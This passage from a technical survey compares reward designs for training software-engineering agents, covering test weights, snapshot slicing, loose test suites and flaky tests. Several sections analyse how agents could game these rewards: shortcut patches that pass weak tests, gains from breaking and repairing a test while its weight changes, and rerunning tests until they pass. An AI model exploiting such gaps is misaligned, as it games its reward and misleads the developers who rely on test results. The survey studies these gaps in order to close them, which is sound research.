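| Scoring rule and benchmark | Without slicing | With slicing | Gain |
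|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted tests, Verified | 35.83% | 38.30% | +2.47 |
| Weighted tests, Pro (Python) | 19.88% | 20.16% | +0.28 |
| Harmonic mean, Verified | 34.45% | 35.55% | +1.10 |
| Harmonic mean, Pro (Python) | 16.92% | 19.36% | +2.44 |

All four differences favour slicing. Step 200 was chosen as the evaluation checkpoint before training began, so the scores aren't inflated by picking the best checkpoint. For the weighted tests on Verified, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.95 to 4.03 points. The gain also grows with the number of attempts, reaching 5 points when only one of eight attempts has to succeed. So the model didn't become more reliable merely by narrowing its range of solutions, a common worry with denser rewards.

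However, slicing helps mainly on Verified under one scoring rule and mainly on Pro under the other, and nothing about the method explains the reversal. Xu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, and their intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for random variation between training runs. A two-point difference between otherwise identical runs would be enough to produce this pattern.

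The run with slicing also produced only about one intermediate slice per hundred rollouts, so slicing changed the credit in at most about 1% of them. On the same rollouts, it raised the share of groups with a signal only from 74.99% to 75.02%. Small changes early in training can add up, but a 2.47-point gain is a lot to expect from 1% of the rollouts. Repeating both runs with a few different seeds would show how much of the gain is due to slicing.

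### Changes, levels or only the outcome

Hu and colleagues compared ways of using a potential on the same tasks. Their potential isn't based on tests, and they keep its final value in the reward, so their results may not carry over to the pass fraction. Each turn gets the undiscounted sum of rewards from that turn onwards, minus the group's average for the same turn number.

The next table applies the three groups' credit rules to the three edits from the 100-test example. It uses the verification potential at full weight, leaves out the outcome reward, and assumes edits twelve turns apart and other rollouts with an average final score of 0.6:

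| Credit rule | Fixing one test | Breaking five tests | Repairing them and fixing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward plus backward credit (Cui and colleagues) | +0.50 | −0.09 | +0.63 |
| All remaining rewards, before subtracting the average (Hu and colleagues) | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| Score minus other rollouts' final average (Xu and colleagues) | −0.10 | −0.23 | +0.40 |

As in the earlier return-to-go calculation, the sum of all remaining rewards doesn't reflect the damage from the edit that broke five tests. Xu and colleagues' rule penalises that edit, but also the good one before it, because the other rollouts finished further ahead. Only the rule that relies mainly on a step's own reward, and so ignores most of what happens later, gives each edit the expected sign.

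Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 264 tasks with one random seed, and tested it on 18 long computing tasks with five attempts each. An attempt can earn a partial score between 0 and 1:

| Reward during training | Average score | Average best of five | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 | |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
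| Current potential at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Change in potential, one average per group | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 10.9 |
| Change in potential, separate average for each turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

Training on the outcome alone produced no measurable improvement, and every version that used a potential function did slightly better. The differences in the table are too small to rank those versions. Rewarding changes in the potential gave the same average score as rewarding its level, and the best version led by only one solved task.

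The level reward made rollouts longer, as the theory predicts when a state is rewarded repeatedly, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted. Each turn has a separate average because there is less potential left to gain late in a rollout, so comparing late turns with an average over the whole rollout makes them all look bad.

The difference in compute is more convincing than the difference in scores, which rests on 18 tasks. With only the outcome reward, the program had to throw away every group whose results were all identical and generate new ones until it had eight usable groups. With the potential, most groups were usable the first time, and an update took 9.0 GPU-hours instead of 16.7. A potential based on tests could save a similar amount of compute on hard tasks, minus what the probes use.

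The potential may have helped because it gave credit to individual steps, or because keeping the final potential gave a signal to groups without a success. A run that added the final potential only once, as a single reward at the end, would separate the two effects, but Hu and colleagues don't include one. In the bug-fixing runs of Cui and colleagues, groups without a success never reached the update, and credit for individual steps was still enough to produce a gain.

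## When some tests matter more than others

The pass fraction gives every required test the same weight, but the number of tests for a behaviour is a poor guide to its importance. Xu and colleagues identify three "imbalances" that make the pass fraction an inaccurate measure of a patch's quality. They found all three in R2E-Gym, the task set they trained on.

Multiplicity imbalance means that some behaviours have many more tests than others. Developers often write one test function and run it on many inputs, which produces a family of tests that tend to pass or fail together. Such families account for 43.0% of the tests in R2E-Gym. Most are small, but a few are large enough to outweigh several other behaviours combined.

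Progress–regression imbalance means pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests, so most of the score rewards the agent for preserving existing behavior. Difficulty imbalance means most tests pass on nearly every patch the model writes, so the tests its patches often fail make up only a small part of the score. The two imbalances overlap a lot because pass-to-pass tests are mostly easy, but some fail-to-pass tests are easy too.

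A task from pandas, a Python library for data tables, shows how multiplicity can reverse a ranking. The issue concerned three internal classes. Using any of them had to trigger a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is going away), and the classes had to disappear from the list of names that the module exposes. An existing function for building blocks of data also had to keep working. Xu and colleagues compare two of the eight final patches:

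| Behaviour | Tests | Patch A passes | Patch B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warnings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Exposed names | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Building blocks of data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tests that all eight patches pass | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Patch A gets one of the three behaviours right and patch B gets two. Patch A still has the higher pass fraction, 0.78 against 0.67, because the warning has three tests, one for each class.

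Scoring fixes and regressions separately makes this worse. If the original code passed the block-building test and the four shared tests, the other four tests are fail-to-pass. Patch A passes three of those four and breaks one of the five pass-to-pass tests, while patch B passes one of the four and breaks nothing. The harmonic mean is 0.77 for A and 0.40 for B, and Cui and colleagues' verification potential is 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B. Both formulas correct the imbalance between progress and regression, but they still count three copies of the warning test as three separate fixes.

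### When the pass fraction is the whole reward

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 with the final pass fraction as its only reward, and the run collapsed. They had decided in advance to stop any run whose validation score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 consecutive steps, and this run's last evaluation was at step 50. With the outcome reward, the same model trained for the full 200 steps and improved from 26.0% to 34.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

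Xu and colleagues attribute this to the ratio reported earlier, where the average penalty for regressions was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. They measured it by scoring patches from their CodeLift run by pass fraction and comparing those that lost working test families overall with those that gained some. If every edit brought either the average gain or the average loss, editing would beat leaving the code alone only if more than 79% of edits were gains (3.71/4.71 = 0.79). CodeLift's own scoring, described below, had a ratio of 1.08, which lowers that threshold to 52%.

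They also checked which patches the training was reinforcing around step 50. Patches that left the pass fraction unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantage. That fits the earlier calculation in which untouched code scored highest in a failed group. But the model had already deteriorated by then, so this share may partly be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

This run is an extreme case of keeping the terminal potential, because it had no separate outcome reward. In the earlier example, where failed attempts left the pass fraction at 0.5 on average, a weight of λ = 0.25 made a fix worth attempting if it would succeed more than about 11% of the time. With the pass fraction alone, that threshold rises to 96%, because a complete solution earns only 0.02 more than doing nothing. The collapse is therefore strong evidence against using the pass fraction as the sole reward, but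 much weaker evidence against adding a small pass-fraction term to an outcome reward.

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the pass fraction with the ordinary outcome reward in competitive programming, where a model writes a complete program for a self-contained puzzle. They trained Qwen3-8B to write and revise programs over up to four turns and tested it on Codeforces problems. The model scored 31.6% with the ordinary outcome reward, and using the pass fraction alone lowered the score to 29.4%. With an outcome reward that also favoured short attempts, the model scored 34.7%, and adding the pass fraction raised the score to 35.8%.

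### The pass fraction in competitive programming

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, ran a more thorough comparison of the two rewards, also in competitive programming. They trained three models on 3,521 problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and changed only the reward. These are the average success rates on 403 test problems:

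| Model and algorithm | One attempt, outcome | One attempt, pass fraction | Any of 16, outcome | Any of 16, pass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, leave-one-out | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

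With one attempt, the two rewards perform about equally except on Qwen3-4B, where the pass fraction does worse. With 16 attempts, the pass fraction scores about two points lower in all four comparisons. Two points is only eight problems, so any one of these gaps could be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. Under GRPO, the pass fraction sped up early training of the DeepSeek model, but the lead later faded.

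Among the groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% had at least three different pass fractions, so a lack of signal wasn't the problem. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the updates moved the model toward correct programs. They picked 392 problems for which every attempt in a group had failed but a stronger model had found a correct program. Applying one small update from the failed group barely raised the probability of the correct program.

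To see why, they had a language model sort the failed attempts into those that needed a small repair and those with the wrong approach, such as an algorithm that was too slow. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of those, the best attempt with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. One brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time. In 225 of the 392 groups, training encouraged at least one attempt with the wrong approach while discouraging a repairable one.

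The update test tracks one correct program per problem, so it could miss an update that makes only other correct programs more probable. But the final success rates are consistent with its results.

The pass fraction led to collapse in repositories but made little difference in contests. The progress–regression imbalance may explain this, because a contest program starts from an empty file and has no pass-to-pass tests. Xu and colleagues' other runs fit this explanation. Training on the harmonic mean, which corrects only that imbalance, did not collapse, while training with tests weighted by difficulty did. The harmonic mean roughly matched the outcome reward, at 34.5% against 34.6%. Balancing fixes against regressions therefore seems to prevent the collapse, but beating the outcome reward probably takes something more.

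### Weights from test results

The general remedy is to give each test t a weight v and use the weighted share of passing tests:

Φ = (sum of v over the passing tests) / (sum of v over all required tests)

The pass fraction is the case where all weights are equal. The other methods differ in how they choose v.

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a language model from the electronics company Xiaomi, gives tests fixed weights based on their difficulty. Several models attempted each programming problem, and the developers sorted the tests into levels by how often the models' programs passed them. Each level has its own score, as subtasks do in the International Olympiad in Informatics. In the "soft" version, each test passed earns an equal share of its level's score. In the "strict" version, a program earns a level's score only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier ones.

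Suppose the 98 pass-to-pass tests in the 100-test example form an easy level, the two fail-to-pass tests form a hard one, and each level carries half the score. Under the soft version, fixing a hard test adds 0.25 and breaking an easy one subtracts 0.005. Under the strict version, breaking one easy test reduces the score to 0, much like Mehta and colleagues' rule that any regression cancels all credit.

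Later versions with three difficulty classes have done poorly. Li and colleagues tried one in competitive programming and got 40.4%, against 40.6% for the outcome reward. Starting with the pass fraction and switching to the outcome reward after a third of the training also gave 40.6%. Xu and colleagues' adaptation for repositories gave tests weights of 1, 2 or 3, and this is the run with difficulty weights that collapsed. The reason may be that a threefold weight has little effect when the other tests outnumber the fail-to-pass tests 49 to 1. If the two fail-to-pass tests weigh 3 and the other 98 weigh 1, the fail-to-pass tests make up 6/104 of the score, or 5.8% instead of 2%.

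Wang and colleagues recompute the weights for every group of attempts. Their method, VeRPO, starts from the share ρ of current attempts that pass a test:

v = exp(−αρ) / N(ρ)

The numerator is larger for tests that few attempts pass, and α sets how much larger. N(ρ) is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate, so a hundred equally easy tests share roughly the weight of one. Without this division, easy tests dominate by sheer number. On 53% of the problems in TACO, the source of the training problems, more than 90% of the tests already passed in over 80% of attempts before training. Weighting by difficulty without dividing by N(ρ) gave 35.1% on Codeforces when combined with the outcome reward, compared with 40.4% for the full formula.

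Equal pass rates don't imply that two tests check the same thing, though. Xu and colleagues' CodeLift instead groups tests that pass on exactly the same final patches. It also groups patches that pass exactly the same tests, so that eight copies of one mistake count once. The difficulty d of a test group is the share of these distinct patch groups that fail it, and its weight is

w = d / (sum of d over all test groups)

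A final patch's score is the total weight of the test groups it passes. An intermediate state's potential is the sum of each group's weight times the share of its tests that pass.

Suppose eight final patches for the 100-test task fall into four kinds, with two patches of each. One kind changes nothing, one fixes the first fail-to-pass test, one makes that fix but breaks five other tests, and one solves the task. Each test's difficulty is the share of patches on which it fails, which is 0.25 for the first fail-to-pass test, 0.75 for the second, 0.25 for each of the five breakable tests and 0 for the remaining 93. Counting the five breakable tests as one group, the difficulties sum to 1.25. Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.2 for the first fail-to-pass test, 0.6 for the second, 0.2 for the five breakable tests together and 0 for the rest.

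The next table compares the rules on these patches. The VeRPO column uses the settings that Xu and colleagues chose when they adapted it (α = 2), scaled so that a full solution scores 1:

| Final patch | Pass fraction | Weights of 1 and 3 | Harmonic mean | VeRPO | CodeLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Fixes one test | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
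| Fixes one, breaks five | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Solves the task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the pass fraction and with the weights of 1 and 3, doing nothing scores nearly as high as solving the task. The harmonic mean rewards the fix well but penalizes the five broken tests very little. VeRPO gives the first fix only 0.04 because the fixed test and the five breakable ones happen to have the same pass rate, 75%, so the six tests share the weight of one. CodeLift separates the fixed test from the other five because they fail on different patches. It adds 0.2 for the fix and subtracts 0.2 for the five regressions.

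In the pandas task, CodeLift gives the three warning tests a combined weight of 0.375, the exposed names 0.375 and block building 0.25. Patch B then scores 0.625 and patch A 0.375, which reverses their order from the pass fraction.

CodeLift's grouping depends on which patches the model writes. Two unrelated tests count as one behaviour in an update if each patch in the group either passes both or fails both. With only eight patches this must happen often, especially on hard tasks where the patches fail in similar ways. A later group with more varied patches might separate the tests.

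### How much CodeLift's weights help

Xu and colleagues trained the same model with each reward and tested it eight times on every task. The table gives the average success rate of one attempt. All the 95% intervals are for the difference from full CodeLift on Verified:

| Training reward | Verified | CodeLift's lead in points | Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 34.63% | 3.67 (2.10 to 5.28) | 16.54% |
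| Harmonic mean | 34.45% | 3.85 (2.20 to 5.55) | 16.92% |
| Harmonic mean with snapshot slicing | 35.55% | 2.75 (1.23 to 4.30) | 19.36% |
| VeRPO weights | 34.45% | 3.85 (2.25 to 5.48) | 19.50% |
| CodeLift weights without slicing | 35.83% | 2.47 (0.95 to 4.03) | 19.88% |
| CodeLift | 38.30% | | 20.16% |

None of the intervals for Verified includes zero. But full CodeLift also uses snapshot slicing, so its lead over the outcome reward isn't due to the weights alone. The run without slicing, which isolates the effect of the weights, beats the outcome reward by 1.20 points on Verified and 3.34 on Pro.

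Each row again comes from a single training run, so variation between runs could account for the smaller gaps. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model on R2E-Gym and found that differences below about two points were within the spread between runs of the same recipe. By that standard, the weights probably helped on Pro, while the gain on Verified could be chance. On Pro, VeRPO's weights come within 0.7 points of full CodeLift, too close to rank them.

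A second set of runs makes CodeLift's overall lead more credible. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 1,100 tasks from a different collection, using both the leave-one-out and GRPO advantages. The model scored 34.6% on Pro before training. Training on the outcome left it at 34.3% and 34.8%, while CodeLift raised it to 36.0% and 35.8%. On Verified, with four attempts per task, CodeLift led outcome training by 2.2 and 4.4 points. These runs all used slicing, so they support the method as a whole but don't show how much the weights contributed.

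CodeLift's effect on what training rewarded is clearer than its effect on scores. Around step 50, 81.6% of the positive advantage under CodeLift went to patches that raised the pass fraction. In the run that used the raw pass fraction, most of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass fraction unchanged.

### Which weights the theorem allows

Any fixed weights give a valid potential, because the weighted share of passing tests depends only on the state of the code. Even putting all the weight on one trivial test wouldn't change the optimal policies if the program set the terminal potential to zero.

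However, the methods in this section don't use their scores as potential functions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes rewards that a developer adds to the task reward from rewards that replace it. The shaping theorems cover only added rewards. *MiMo*, Li and colleagues' pass-fraction runs and CodeLift all replace the outcome reward with a score. VeRPO keeps an outcome reward, but adds the score itself at each turn instead of the change in score. In all of these methods, the weights affect which imperfect policy training leads to.

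Changing test weights during training can also reward an agent for breaking and repairing a test, even with a proper potential. Suppose all tests pass, so Φ = 1, and one test has a weight of 0.1. The agent breaks that test and loses 0.1. The training program then raises the test's weight to 0.3, and the agent repairs it and gains 0.3. With γ = 1, the agent has gained a net 0.2 for returning to the code it started with.

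Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that the earlier proofs assumed a state's potential never changes, and they removed that assumption. Their shaping reward uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

F = γΦ(after, at arrival) − Φ(before, at departure)

In the example, the state with the broken test has Φ = 0.9 under the old weights and 0.7 under the new ones. If the agent idles while the weights change, that step now earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The three rewards, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3, add up to zero. As before, the terminal potential must be zero, or at least independent of the agent's last action.

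This matters in practice only if the test weights change during a rollout. That could happen in Liu and colleagues' set-up, where the model keeps generating while training updates it, so one rollout can span several versions of the model. A program that revised the test weights at every update would need Devlin and Kudenko's form. It is simpler to score each whole rollout with one set of test weights, which makes the potential static for that rollout.

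CodeLift uses one set of weights per group but calculates them after the rollouts have finished. The potential of a state at step 10 therefore depends on which tests fail at the end of the rollouts, including the one that contains the state. Devlin and Kudenko's result doesn't cover this case. Bahrpeyma explains that invariance in the original task doesn't follow when a potential depends on the current policy, and that the time-indexed argument requires each potential to be known when the agent reaches the state.

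Comparing rollouts within a group removes part of the difficulty. All rollouts in a group share the same weights, so they start with the same potential whatever those weights are. If the terminal potential is zero and there is no discounting, shaping therefore leaves the outcome advantages unchanged, and late weights neither distort nor improve the comparison of whole rollouts. If the program keeps the terminal potential or credits each step with its own reward, the weights do affect the update, and the theorem doesn't rule out distortion.

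A developer who wants weights that don't depend on the current rollouts could use the weights from the last time the model attempted the task, but they would be out of date. Xu and colleagues had 4,455 tasks and used 64 per step, so about 70 training steps passed between attempts at the same task.

### Tests that cost nothing to break

Under CodeLift's rule, a test that every final patch passes has difficulty d = 0 and therefore zero weight. Breaking or repairing that test midway doesn't change Φ, which is a drawback when the reward is meant to penalize broken tests.

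In the worked example, 93 of the 100 tests have zero weight. Suppose that, partway through a rollout, the agent has fixed both fail-to-pass tests and kept the five breakable tests working, but has broken the other 93. The pass fraction is 0.07 and the code would fail grading, yet CodeLift's score is 1, the same as for a complete solution. If the agent ran its own tests at that point, snapshot slicing would give the stretch of work leading up to it the advantage of a full success. Cui and colleagues' verification potential would subtract 0.57 for breaking the 93 tests.

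Xu and colleagues found that tests that every patch passed held most of the total weight under the pass fraction, and CodeLift sets that weight to zero. In real code, an error that breaks 93 tests would usually also break some that still have weight. The missing import did so in the aiohttp task, where a snapshot passing 63 of 66 tests scored 0. The zero weights matter more for a narrow regression in code that no final patch damages.

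The rule is defensible because a test has zero weight only if every rollout in the group left it working. Any damage was therefore temporary, and under a proper potential the reward for the repair would have cancelled the penalty. An agent in the middle of a necessary restructuring also avoids an undeserved penalty. The drawback is that training can't discourage careless edits as long as the agent repairs them in time. If a rollout runs out of budget before the repair, its final patch fails the test, and the test regains weight for that group.

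A small flat penalty for any broken pass-to-pass test, as in Cui and colleagues' formula, would close the gap, but none of the runs described here combined the two.

At the other extreme, a test that every final patch fails has d = 1, the largest possible difficulty. It can't distinguish the final patches, but it takes weight from the tests that can. Adding one such test to the worked example raises the sum of the difficulties from 1.25 to 2.25 and shrinks every difference between patches by 44%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo the shrinkage, but the leave-one-out method would not. The high weight is useful if the model can learn to pass the test, because the first patch to pass it will get a large reward, but it serves no purpose if no reasonable patch can pass.

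### Behaviour that no test covers

Reweighting can only shift reward among existing tests, and those tests may miss part of what an issue asks for. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens, starting with 17,861 training tasks from three public collections, including R2E-Gym. In every task, the tests already distinguished the original code from the human-written fix.

An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then examined each task with access to the human fix and the tests. It wrote incorrect patches that a competent programmer might produce from the issue alone, such as one that fixes the reported example but not the general case. A program graded them exactly as in training. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), a wrong patch earned full reward. The true share is probably higher, because the agent may have missed such patches on other tasks, although a language model judged which patches were wrong.

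The agent also wrote correct patches that worked differently from the human fix. On 17.6% of the tasks, the tests were too strict, typically because they required details of the human implementation that weren't in the issue. Such tests are a particular problem for difficulty weights, because *MiMo*, VeRPO and CodeLift all treat a rarely passed test as hard when it may instead be unfair. They would then give the largest reward for guessing those details.

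For the tasks with loose tests, Liu and colleagues kept the issue and the code and strengthened the tests. The human fix still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour. This worked for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones:

| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
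|---|---|---|
| Solved on SWE-bench Verified | at most 55.5%, up to step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
| Training tasks solved by all eight rollouts, by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The model trained with stronger tests appeared to master fewer training tasks but scored 3.6 points higher on new ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in mastery to false successes. If they are right, the other model could pass nearly three in ten of its supposedly mastered tasks without fixing the bug. Most of their comparisons rest on one run per setting, but the 3.6-point lead exceeds the two-point spread they saw between runs, and the model trained with stronger tests was ahead at every matched step.

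The experiment used a pass-or-fail reward, so it doesn't test a potential directly. But a loose test suite would distort a potential in the same way. A shortcut that passes every test raises Φ to 1, so the step that introduces it gets the full reward for a fix. If the agent then replaces the shortcut with a proper repair, it earns nothing for that step, and it may lose reward if tests break along the way. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal for the outcome reward, and the shortcut earns that reward too.

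The theorem suggests that a developer with limited time for writing tests should strengthen the final grading first. If the program uses the stronger tests for the outcome reward and sets the terminal potential to zero, Φ can still come from the old, loose suite without making the shortcut optimal. The agent would earn a step reward when it writes the shortcut and lose the same amount at submission. Adding the new tests to the probes could also help, particularly on tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, where Φ can't rise until the whole fix works. If the new tests cover separate parts of the fix, the agent can earn reward for completing one part before the rest.

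## Flaky tests and a noisy potential

All the potentials described so far assume that a test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. If it fails just after one edit and passes after the next, the training program first records a regression that the agent didn't cause, then rewards a repair that the agent didn't make.

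### Why tests flake, and how often

Many flaky tests depend on timing. A test might wait half a second for a background task and fail when a busy machine delays that task. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuing software development, lists time-sensitive checks as a common cause of flakiness, along with race conditions between threads, random data and outside services.

Other tests depend on the order in which they run, because something that an earlier test left behind can make them pass or fail. *NeuroFlake* (2026), a system for classifying flaky tests, cites a collection of 422 flaky tests from 82 projects, where 50.5% of the tests were order-dependent. Such tests are stable if they always run in the same order, but their results can change when tests run in parallel or when only the tests that an edit could affect are run. In another collection that *NeuroFlake* describes, 280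 of 8,574 Java tests (3.3%) were flaky.

Leftover state can also come from the agent. *BenchMeUp* (2026), a system in which agents build benchmark tasks, replays each agent's scripts in a fresh container. For 108 of the 198 tasks, at least one stage ran properly for the agent but not in the fresh container, usually because the build needed software or files left from the agent's earlier work.

The program that reads the test results can also introduce errors. Badertdinov and colleagues found that the order and names of tests in the printed output can vary between runs in Scala and similar languages, so they use structured reports where possible.

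Measured rates of flaky tests in SWE-bench differ widely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of sampling many solutions per problem, found flaky tests in 34 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. One more problem was flaky on only some machines, apparently because its environment didn't pin package versions.

In 2026, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* found much less instability. It reran 1,929 evaluations from SWE-bench Verified three times each, and only two gave inconsistent verdicts, both on the same task. Reducing the CPU limit from 4 to 0.25 changed the majority verdict only for those two evaluations.

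Changes in the environment mattered more than repetition. In 23 evaluations (1.19%), every rerun gave a different verdict from the recorded one. Nine of these needed a web address that the offline sandbox couldn't reach, seven followed a revision of the list of required tests, and the other seven didn't recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the sandbox images changed 16 verdicts (0.83%). A test that always fails in the training sandbox makes the task unsolvable for every rollout, even though the test isn't flaky.

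An analysis by Xu and colleagues provides an indirect check on the effect of flaky tests in R2E-Gym. When they excluded issues whose original code gave inconsistent test results, the ratio of regression penalties to progress rewards fell only from 3.71 to 3.68, so flaky tests didn't cause that imbalance.

Tests written by language models may be less stable than those written by people. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests written by agents and people for open-source projects and found non-deterministic code in 5.2% of the agents' tests and 3.1% of the human ones. This matters for training sets with generated tests, such as R2E-Gym.

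### What a few repeat runs can catch

Builders of training sets usually filter out flaky tests by running them several times before training. Badertdinov and colleagues run each candidate task three times and keep it only if every test result stays the same. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) builds each environment three times and runs the human-written fix in three separate containers. *SWE-Milestone* also uses three runs, but removes only the flaky tests and keeps the task. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cut 140,000 generated bugs to 60,000, partly by removing those whose failures weren't reproducible.

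Stricter filters can take hours to run and discard many bug fixes. *GitBug-Java* (2024) ran each candidate fix five times without internet access, which took nearly 12 hours. It kept 228 fixes and dropped 100 that were flaky or needed the network.

Three runs catch the worst tests and miss most of the others. If a test fails by chance with probability f, all three runs agree with probability (1 − f)³ + f³. The table gives the chance that a flaky test escapes detection:

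| Chance of a false failure per run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

Researchers who study flaky tests therefore repeat them far more often. *FlakyGuard* (2025), which repairs flaky tests at Uber, runs each test 1,000 times to capture one failure. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) uses 10,000 runs for each of 23 releases and warns that even this doesn't guarantee finding the rarest cases.

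Cui and colleagues used 1,952 bug-fixing tasks. At 7.31 seconds per run, running every task's test suite three times would take about 12 hours of machine time, and a thousand runs of each would take nearly 4,000 hours. These runs cover only the original code and the human-written fix, but an agent's half-finished code may make other tests flaky.

### How much noise a probe adds

Call the measured share of passing tests after a probe a reading. It equals Φ plus an error:

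reading = Φ(state) + error

Suppose all 100 required tests should pass, but five of them pass only 90% of the time, independently of one another. The expected share of passing tests is 0.995. Each flaky test has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the measured share has a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.09)/100 = 0.0067. A step reward is the difference between two measured shares, so its standard deviation is higher, at 0.0095, which is about the 0.01 that one test contributes.

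With this much noise, an edit that changes nothing gets a nonzero reward 54% of the time. An edit that fixes one stable test gets a zero or negative reward 27% of the time. If the five tests depend on the same server and fail together, the standard deviation of a step reward rises to 0.021, because their errors no longer average out.

The total for the rollout is less noisy than this suggests, provided that the program uses each reading twice, as the "after" value for one step and the "before" value for the next. In the example with three edits, suppose one test flakes in the probe after the first edit, so the program counts 98 passing tests instead of 99:

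| Readings | First edit | Second edit | Third edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flake | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Flake after the first edit, reading used twice | 0 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Same flake, but a new probe before the second edit | 0 | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

When the program reuses the reading, the error cancels in the total but misassigns the credit. The first edit gets no reward for its fix, and the second gets a smaller penalty for breaking five tests. If the program instead runs a new probe before each edit, the errors stay in the total and accumulate. If each state had this much noise, the total over the 26.5 probes of an average whole-repository rollout would have a standard deviation of 0.049 with new probes, compared with 0.0095 with reused readings.

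Cui and colleagues keep the previous test results until the repository changes, so a false loss is followed by a false gain at the next edit, on average about twelve turns later. Their backward credit then gives the turns before that edit a small share of the false gain. If tests are equally flaky in all states, these errors average out over many rollouts, so they make training noisier but don't bias it.

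### When invariance survives the noise

If the program uses each reading of the pass share twice and sets the terminal potential to zero, flaky tests can't change which policy is best for the measured outcome reward. All readings after the first cancel within each rollout, whatever their errors. Only the first reading remains, and the agent can't influence it because it measures the original code.

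If the program takes new readings for each step, invariance holds only on average, and only if the chance of a flake depends only on the state of the code. The expected reading is then the average of the tests' pass probabilities, which is fixed for each state and is therefore itself a potential. It differs slightly from the intended one. In a suite of 100 tests, breaking a test that passes 90% of the time lowers the expected reading by 0.009 instead of 0.01.

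None of the training runs described so far for software-engineering agents sets the terminal potential to zero. If a run keeps the final measured share of passing tests in the reward, or credits each step mainly with its own reward, anything besides the code that changes the measured share can also change what the agent learns. This can happen in three ways.

**The agent's actions can affect flakiness.** Suppose ten timing-sensitive tests always pass on an idle machine but pass only 80% of the time while the agent's forgotten background job is running. The expected reading falls from 1.00 to 0.98 for the same code, and stopping the job earns as much as fixing two tests. Testing in a separate sandbox removes most of this influence, but not all of it if the sandboxes share processors, as they do on the system that Cui and colleagues use. (A race condition in the agent's own code is different.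 It belongs to the state of the code, and a lower expected reading is the right response.)

**Rerunning until a test passes can hide real faults.** If an edit makes a test fail half the time, up to ten attempts will produce at least one pass 99.9% of the time, so the agent loses almost no reward for the damage. With a fixed number of attempts, the expected share of passing tests still depends only on the code. But if the program runs the tests whenever the agent does and keeps the best result, the agent can raise the measured share by rerunning the tests without editing anything. For example, a broken test that passes by luck 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

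**Leftover state can give identical code two different pass rates.** Suppose one test run leaves behind a database that makes ten of 100 tests fail in the next run. The pass rate drops by 0.10, and the drop is wrongly attributed to the agent's latest edit. Cui and colleagues replay successive edits in the same shadow sandbox, so this could happen in their setup if tests don't clean up after themselves. Averaging over rollouts wouldn't remove the error, because leftover state of this kind always lowers the later pass rates. Starting each probe from a fresh copy of the sandbox would prevent the error, but each copy would take time to set up.

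### Rewards that depend on every test

A reward that changes when any one test fails is much more sensitive to flaky tests than the pass fraction is. In Cui and colleagues' formula, the potential drops by a flat 0.1 if any pass-to-pass test fails. If each of 100 such tests fails spuriously 0.1% of the time, a probe of undamaged code triggers that penalty with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. With 1,000 tests, the probability is 63%.

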